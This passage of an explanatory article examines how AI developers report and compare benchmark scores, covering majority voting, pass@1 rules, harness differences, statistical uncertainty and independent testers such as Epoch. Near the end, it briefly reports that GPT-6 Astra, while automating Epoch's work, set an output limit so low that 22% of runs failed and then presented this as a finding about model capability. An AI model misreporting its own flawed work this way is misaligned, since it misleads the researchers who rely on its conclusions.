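Models that score well on such exams can still fail easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested models on simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right in a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a question.

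## How should companies compare their models with rivals'?

In the MMLU dispute, Google and Microsoft each published the highest score they could get from a model and explained the method somewhere. Under a stricter rule, companies would report a single attempt per question, using the same settings for every model. They could also leave comparisons to testers who don't sell a model. The industry has tried all three approaches since 2023, and none has ended the disputes.

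### Publishing the best result

The case for publishing the best result is that a test should show what a model can do, and a plain prompt can hide it. Nobody would have known that GPT-4 could score 90% on MMLU if Microsoft had only given it five examples and asked for a direct answer. The complaint that users can't get the high-scoring mode is also weaker now. Scientific American reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offered its Grok 4 model for $30 a month and a package with multiple agents for $300. Customers deciding whether to pay for the more expensive version need to know how well it performs.

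Comparisons go wrong when a company puts its best score beside a rival's ordinary one, as xAI did with Grok 3 in February 2025. xAI tested Grok 3 and the smaller Grok 3 mini on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. The problems were only days old, so they were unlikely to be in the models' training data. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reports a score of 93.3% for Grok 3, labelled "cons@64", a majority vote over 64 attempts at each problem.

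Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) also lists xAI's single-attempt scores and the score the testing site MathArena reported for OpenAI's o3-mini-high.

| Model | One attempt | Vote over 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | not on xAI's graph |

TechCrunch's account of the dispute, reposted by Kowatek, describes an xAI graph in which both Grok models beat o3-mini-high, OpenAI's best available model at the time. OpenAI employees objected that the graph left out o3-mini-high's score at cons@64. One of xAI's co-founders insisted that xAI was in the right.

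xAI did name its method in the same sentence as the score, which is more than Google's blog post did in 2023. But the label doesn't tell a reader which model is better. With one attempt each, o3-mini-high led Grok 3 by 9.3 points, or about three of the 30 problems in the year's two papers. To draw level with Grok 3's voted score it needed another 6.7 points, and voting had given Grok 3 mini 8.8. Voting even reversed the order of xAI's own two models.

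Voting can also raise scores more on AIME than on MMLU. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so wrong attempts can spread across far more answers than MMLU's four choices, and the right answer can win with a minority of the votes.

The missing score would have taken little compute to get. Sixty-four attempts at 30 problems make 1,920 solutions, a tiny fraction of the number Google needed to run GPT-4 on MMLU. Google's technical report was better in this respect because it at least included the matched score. Disclosing the method is a weak safeguard if the rival's model isn't tested the same way.

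xAI seems to have become more generous since. According to Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* (2026), its launch table for Grok 4.6 gave rivals the best of their self-reported or publicly available scores, and rivals had the top score on seven of the ten tests. This rule protects rivals from having a low or outdated score quoted against them, but it still mixes methods.

### One attempt each

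Reporting one attempt stops companies from choosing how many samples to draw, and it is closer to what most users get. Google has adopted this rule. According to its *Model Evaluation* (2026), the methods note for Gemini 3.5 Flash, all Gemini scores are pass@1 (one attempt per question) unless marked otherwise. Google's definition of "single attempt" rules out majority voting and "parallel test-time compute", which is extra computation run on the same question at the same time. Gemini Ultra's 90.0% would not qualify as a single-attempt score under this definition.

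Google still runs some smaller tests several times, but it averages the results instead of voting. Averaging makes a score less noisy without raising it. If a model solves a problem in three of five runs, averaging gives it 60% of the mark, while voting gives it the full mark.

Google has been slower to change how it gets its rivals' scores. By default it uses the scores they report, at their highest reasoning setting where one is available. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* follows the same policy for another model, and Google ran rival models through their APIs only where it could find no self-reported or official leaderboard score, as on the 2025 International Math Olympiad.

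A company that runs a rival's model may do it badly, by accident or on purpose, so quoting the rival's own figure avoids suspicion. But the rival chose the prompts and tools behind that figure, so two pass@1 scores in the same row of a table may come from quite different tests.

The Gemini 3.5 Flash note has good and bad examples of how to compare models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a computer's command line, all the scores come from the same default harness, although Google ran only its own models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Google ran Gemini in an internal version of Antigravity, its own coding tool, but used the scores its rivals had reported for their models. For five of the 13 tests, Google relied entirely on outside leaderboards.

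The harness matters so much because these are tests of agents, models that work through a task by running commands, reading the results and trying again. The harness determines which tools an agent can use and how long it can work. A pass@1 label limits only the number of final answers, so a coding agent may still run its program, see it fail and repair it dozens of times before submitting it.

### Coding agents in September 2026

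Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all released new models in the first days of September 2026. On DeepSWE v1.1, a coding test, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1% and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 67.4%. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) warned that these scores don't come from one controlled experiment, though they look like points on one leaderboard. A score on such a test depends on both the model and the harness. Marie gives the example of the SWE-agent team, who raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 points without changing the model.

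The suspicion of mismatched harnesses is weakest for Meta, the company with the highest score. Meta's product page, *Muse Spark 1.3*, gives each model's effort setting but doesn't name a harness. According to Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026), Meta explained in a separate document that it had used mini-swe-agent and had taken its rivals' scores from the test's public leaderboard, which runs every model in the same harness. Meta's comparison was therefore fairly closely matched.

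Meta's comparison had other weaknesses. Meta tested its own model, gave no margin of error, and used a "max" reasoning mode that it had not yet released to developers. The public leaderboard did not list the result as of 4 September. Meta also compared Muse Spark with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5, not with GPT-6 or Fable 5.1, although GPT-6 did not come out until the day after Muse Spark.

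OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has 17 footnotes, many of them about test conditions, but none gives a harness or a source for the DeepSWE row. Marie points out that the 67.4% for Fable 5.1 matches the figure in Anthropic's system card, the technical document released with the model. The figures for Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash match the public leaderboard after rounding. OpenAI probably copied all three, which would be fine if it had said so. It does disclose that its scores are the maximum at any effort level, a practice that tends to pick out lucky runs.

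Anthropic disclosed more about uncertainty on at least one test. Its launch table for Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, gives standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model, according to Vellum, a company that blogs about model releases. OpenAI's footnotes also mention changes that Anthropic made to two other tests and described in its system card.

The DeepSWE ranking is doubtful because the gaps between models could be due to chance. The test has 113 tasks, so by the formula used earlier for MMLU, a score of about 75% has a standard error of about 4 points. Muse Spark leads GPT-6 by 1.3 points, or between one and two tasks. Its 8-point lead over Fable 5.1 is only about 1.3 times the standard error of the gap, short of the usual threshold of two, though the error is probably a little smaller because the models were tested on the same tasks. Lee reports the opposite order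 for GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, with Fable 5.1 ahead by 167 to 164 on a combined index of programming tests.

Other rows show that scores on a test with the same name may not be comparable. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate a computer, and AutomationBench tests business workflows. Each row below covers a single model, so the differences must come from the testing. Anthropic's figures are as Marie quotes them.

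| Model and test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 | 75.4% | 70.2% | 68.3% |
| Opus 5 on AutomationBench | 26.9% | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench | 19.6% | 18.1% | 46.7% |

OpenAI explains part of the first row by noting that it used the official settings on a subset of tasks that work without internet access, whereas Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading. Meta's 68.3% includes partial credit for unfinished tasks, but Opus 5 gets 31.4% under Meta's all-or-nothing scoring.

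The harness made an even larger difference on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model handles unfamiliar environments. According to EconoTimes (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded 62.7% for GPT-6 with its standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to the provider. OpenAI put the 99.9% in its announcement. In a footnote, it said that its harness changes two settings to better match real-world use and that the changes don't target this test.

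If OpenAI's customers do get those settings, the higher score is informative. But OpenAI compares it with Opus 5's 30.2% without saying which harness produced that number. GPT-6 leads with either of its scores, so this is a milder case than Gemini Ultra's, where the order of the models changed with the method. Here the harness determines whether GPT-6 has practically finished the test, as OpenAI claims, or still fails a good part of it.

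### Leaving it to outside testers

Outside testers can run every model in the same way, and they have no model of their own to promote. How much they are needed depends on how far companies' own scores can be trusted. Epoch AI, a research group, compared companies' published scores with its own results on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The comparison covered eight leading models, each from a different developer and released between 2023 and 2025.

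| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Gap in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
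| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

No gap is larger than one standard error. Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare and found no evidence that developers had raised their scores by majority voting. A gain as large as the 16 points that voting gave Grok 3 on AIME would have stood out.

Epoch's test would not have detected modest inflation. With these standard errors, a gap must reach about 4 to 6 points to be significant, so a developer could add three points to its score and pass. The errors are about as large as one would expect from chance in which 198 questions are on the test. But Epoch and the developers used the same questions, so much of that chance variation should cancel out when their scores are compared, and the check is probably more lenient than it had to be.

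The direction of the gaps is also a little suspicious. Developers reported seven of the scores themselves (Mistral's came from a third party whose result the company endorsed), and six of those seven are higher than Epoch's. Across all seven, the developers' scores are higher by an average of 1.1 points. If each gap were equally likely to go either way, six or more of the seven would be higher about one time in 16. That is weak evidence, though it fits with Stanford's reruns of MMLU, in which all eight models offered only as a service scored below their developers' figures. But developers may simply know which settings suit their models. Epoch also tested only one model per developer on one benchmark, and the harness affects scores much less on a multiple-choice test than on a coding task.

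Outside testing puts secrets at risk on both sides. Questions sent to a company's servers may end up in training data, and Google's HellaSwag experiment showed how much even related text can raise a score. A company that hands over its model instead risks losing its most valuable property. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes Google's attempt to avoid both risks. Google and four partners, including Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the benchmarking group MLCommons, tested a Gemini Flash Lite model inside a sealed computing environment. Cryptographic checks let each side confirm that Google can't see the questions and the testers can't see the model's weights, the numbers that make it work.

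This protects against contamination better than a promise not to keep logs. It would not have settled the disputes over Gemini Ultra, Grok 3 or GPT-6, which were about settings. Someone still has to choose the prompt, the number of attempts, the reasoning effort and the harness. The pilot also covered only one model from one company. Google could still compare an uncontaminated score from such a test with a rival's score from another source.

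Testers also make choices that change the ranking. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) found that comparisons of the two models relied on Fable 5.1's 66 to 61 lead on an outdated version of a widely used independent index. The models tied at 53 on the current version. In November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked the newer GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, which used 206 tasks from 11 fields. They chose the fields where they expect AI to matter most and deliberately left out others, such as government and real estate. A tester who included those fields might get a different winner.

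The testers are also not entirely separate from the companies. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 quotes praise from Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation and Greg Burnham of Epoch. There is no sign that this softened their results. The foundation recorded the 62.7% as well as the 99.9%, and Burnham later co-wrote a fairly unflattering report on how GPT-6 handles Epoch's own work.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 65%, and they were also close on Epoch's general index of benchmark scores, at 166 and 164. One of GPT-6's failures was a benchmarking mistake. In a pilot experiment on other models, it set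 the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, and then reported this as a key finding about what the models could do.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models on Epoch's work tasks, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, and none met the standard for an employee either. The tasks all come from one research organisation, so an employer with different work might get a different result.
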